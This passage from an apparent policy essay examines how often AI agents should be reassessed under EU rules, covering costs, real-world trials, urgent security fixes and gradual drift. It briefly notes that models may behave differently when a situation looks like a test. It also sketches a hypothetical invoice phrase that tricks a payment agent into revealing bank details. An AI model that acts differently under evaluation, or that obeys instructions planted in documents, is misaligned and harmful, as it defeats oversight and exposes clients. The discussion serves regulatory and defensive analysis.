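The comparison exaggerates how often a typical agent changes. The leading model changes when a better one comes out, often from a competitor, but many operators will keep the model they have. The comparison also makes EU certificates look worse than they are, because a substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate hasn't expired. If that rule works, the five-year limit is a reasonable backstop. But if providers can describe most model swaps as planned, the expiry date may be the only thing that triggers a new assessment, and five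 years is far too long for an agent whose operator always buys the best model.

Clients often can't check how old the evidence is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, few of which come with published safety results. A retest protects clients better if they can see its date, the configuration tested and the results.

### What frequent assessment costs

Frequent assessment favours large operators, because an assessment costs about the same however many clients an agent has. Suppose each assessment costs €20,000. An annual assessment would cost one cent per payment for an operator that handles two million payments a year, and €1 for one that handles 20,000. Repeating it every seven weeks would raise those costs to about 7 cents and €7. Few clients would pay €7 extra to settle a €50 bill, so the small operator would probably leave the market, however good its agent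 was.

The Omnibus eases part of this burden by letting small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. But this doesn't make the testing itself cheaper. A marketplace could help by paying for a small operator's first assessment, or by sharing test results among operators whose agents use the same model, so that each pays only to test what it added.

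Tests can also miss how an agent behaves in use. A model may behave better or worse than usual when its situation looks like a test. GPT-6 Astra may have behaved worse for this reason in AISI's simulations. CERRE notes that developers already try new versions on real users, for instance by sending a random share of requests to the updated model and comparing the results.

Such trials could cause a legal problem under the AI Act. The Act exempts research and testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Separate rules allow that testing for high-risk systems, but require a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the participants' informed consent. CERRE asks whether trying an update inside a product already on the market counts as research or as deployment of a modified system, which could itself require a new assessment. If it counts as deployment,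 the provider might have to assess the update before collecting the most useful evidence about it.

The most dangerous drawback of requiring a new assessment after a change is that it can delay security fixes. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase in an invoice makes the bakery's agent reveal its clients' bank details. The operator writes a fix the same afternoon, but a new assessment takes three weeks. If the operator has to wait for it, every client stays exposed to a known flaw in the meantime. If the operator installs the fix at once, it could lose its certificate, so it might put the fix off, as with version-bound permits.

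EU product rules suggest a way to handle urgent fixes. According to CERRE, the official guide to those rules, the Blue Guide, lets manufacturers treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law has a similar test, based on whether an update introduces new risks or increases old ones. An operator could therefore install an urgent fix immediately, report it the same day and have the assessor examine it afterwards. Until then, clients could lower the agent's spending limit. The assessor should still check the update's contents, because an operator could label a new model a "security fix".

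### When can an assessment last longer?

Repeating the same test on an unchanged agent reveals little. The bakery's agent paid 990 of 1,000 test invoices correctly in January, so its true success rate on such invoices is probably between 98.2% and 99.5%. If it got the same result on another 1,000 in June, the range would narrow only slightly, to 98.5–99.4%. The tester would do more good in June by trying new attacks or testing an agent whose model had just changed.

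Minor changes don't always justify a full assessment either. Even when EU law requires one after a substantial modification, the Blue Guide says the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. If the operator of a payment agent corrects the spelling in its monthly reports, a tester could confirm that nothing else had changed and keep the earlier results of the payment tests. CERRE argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, because companies might otherwise stop improving their systems. The companies that supported its series would benefit from that, but clients also lose if operators avoid improvements.

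But small changes can add up. Suppose an agent processes 99% of invoices correctly, and each update lowers that rate by half a percentage point. In a test with 1,000 invoices, the original version would fail about 10 and the next about 15, a difference that could easily be luck. After ten such updates, the rate would be 94%, although no single update looked harmful. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' costs. The tester should compare the current version with the one that earned the certificate, not with last month's version, because 60 failures against 10 would be hard to miss.

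How long a certificate should last also depends on what could change outside the agent. An agent that translates recipes offline handles much the same text every year, so if its configuration stays fixed, its certificate might reasonably last two years. A payment agent reads invoices from strangers, some of whom look for new ways to deceive it. Its resistance to such attacks may need testing every quarter, even if its operator never changes it.
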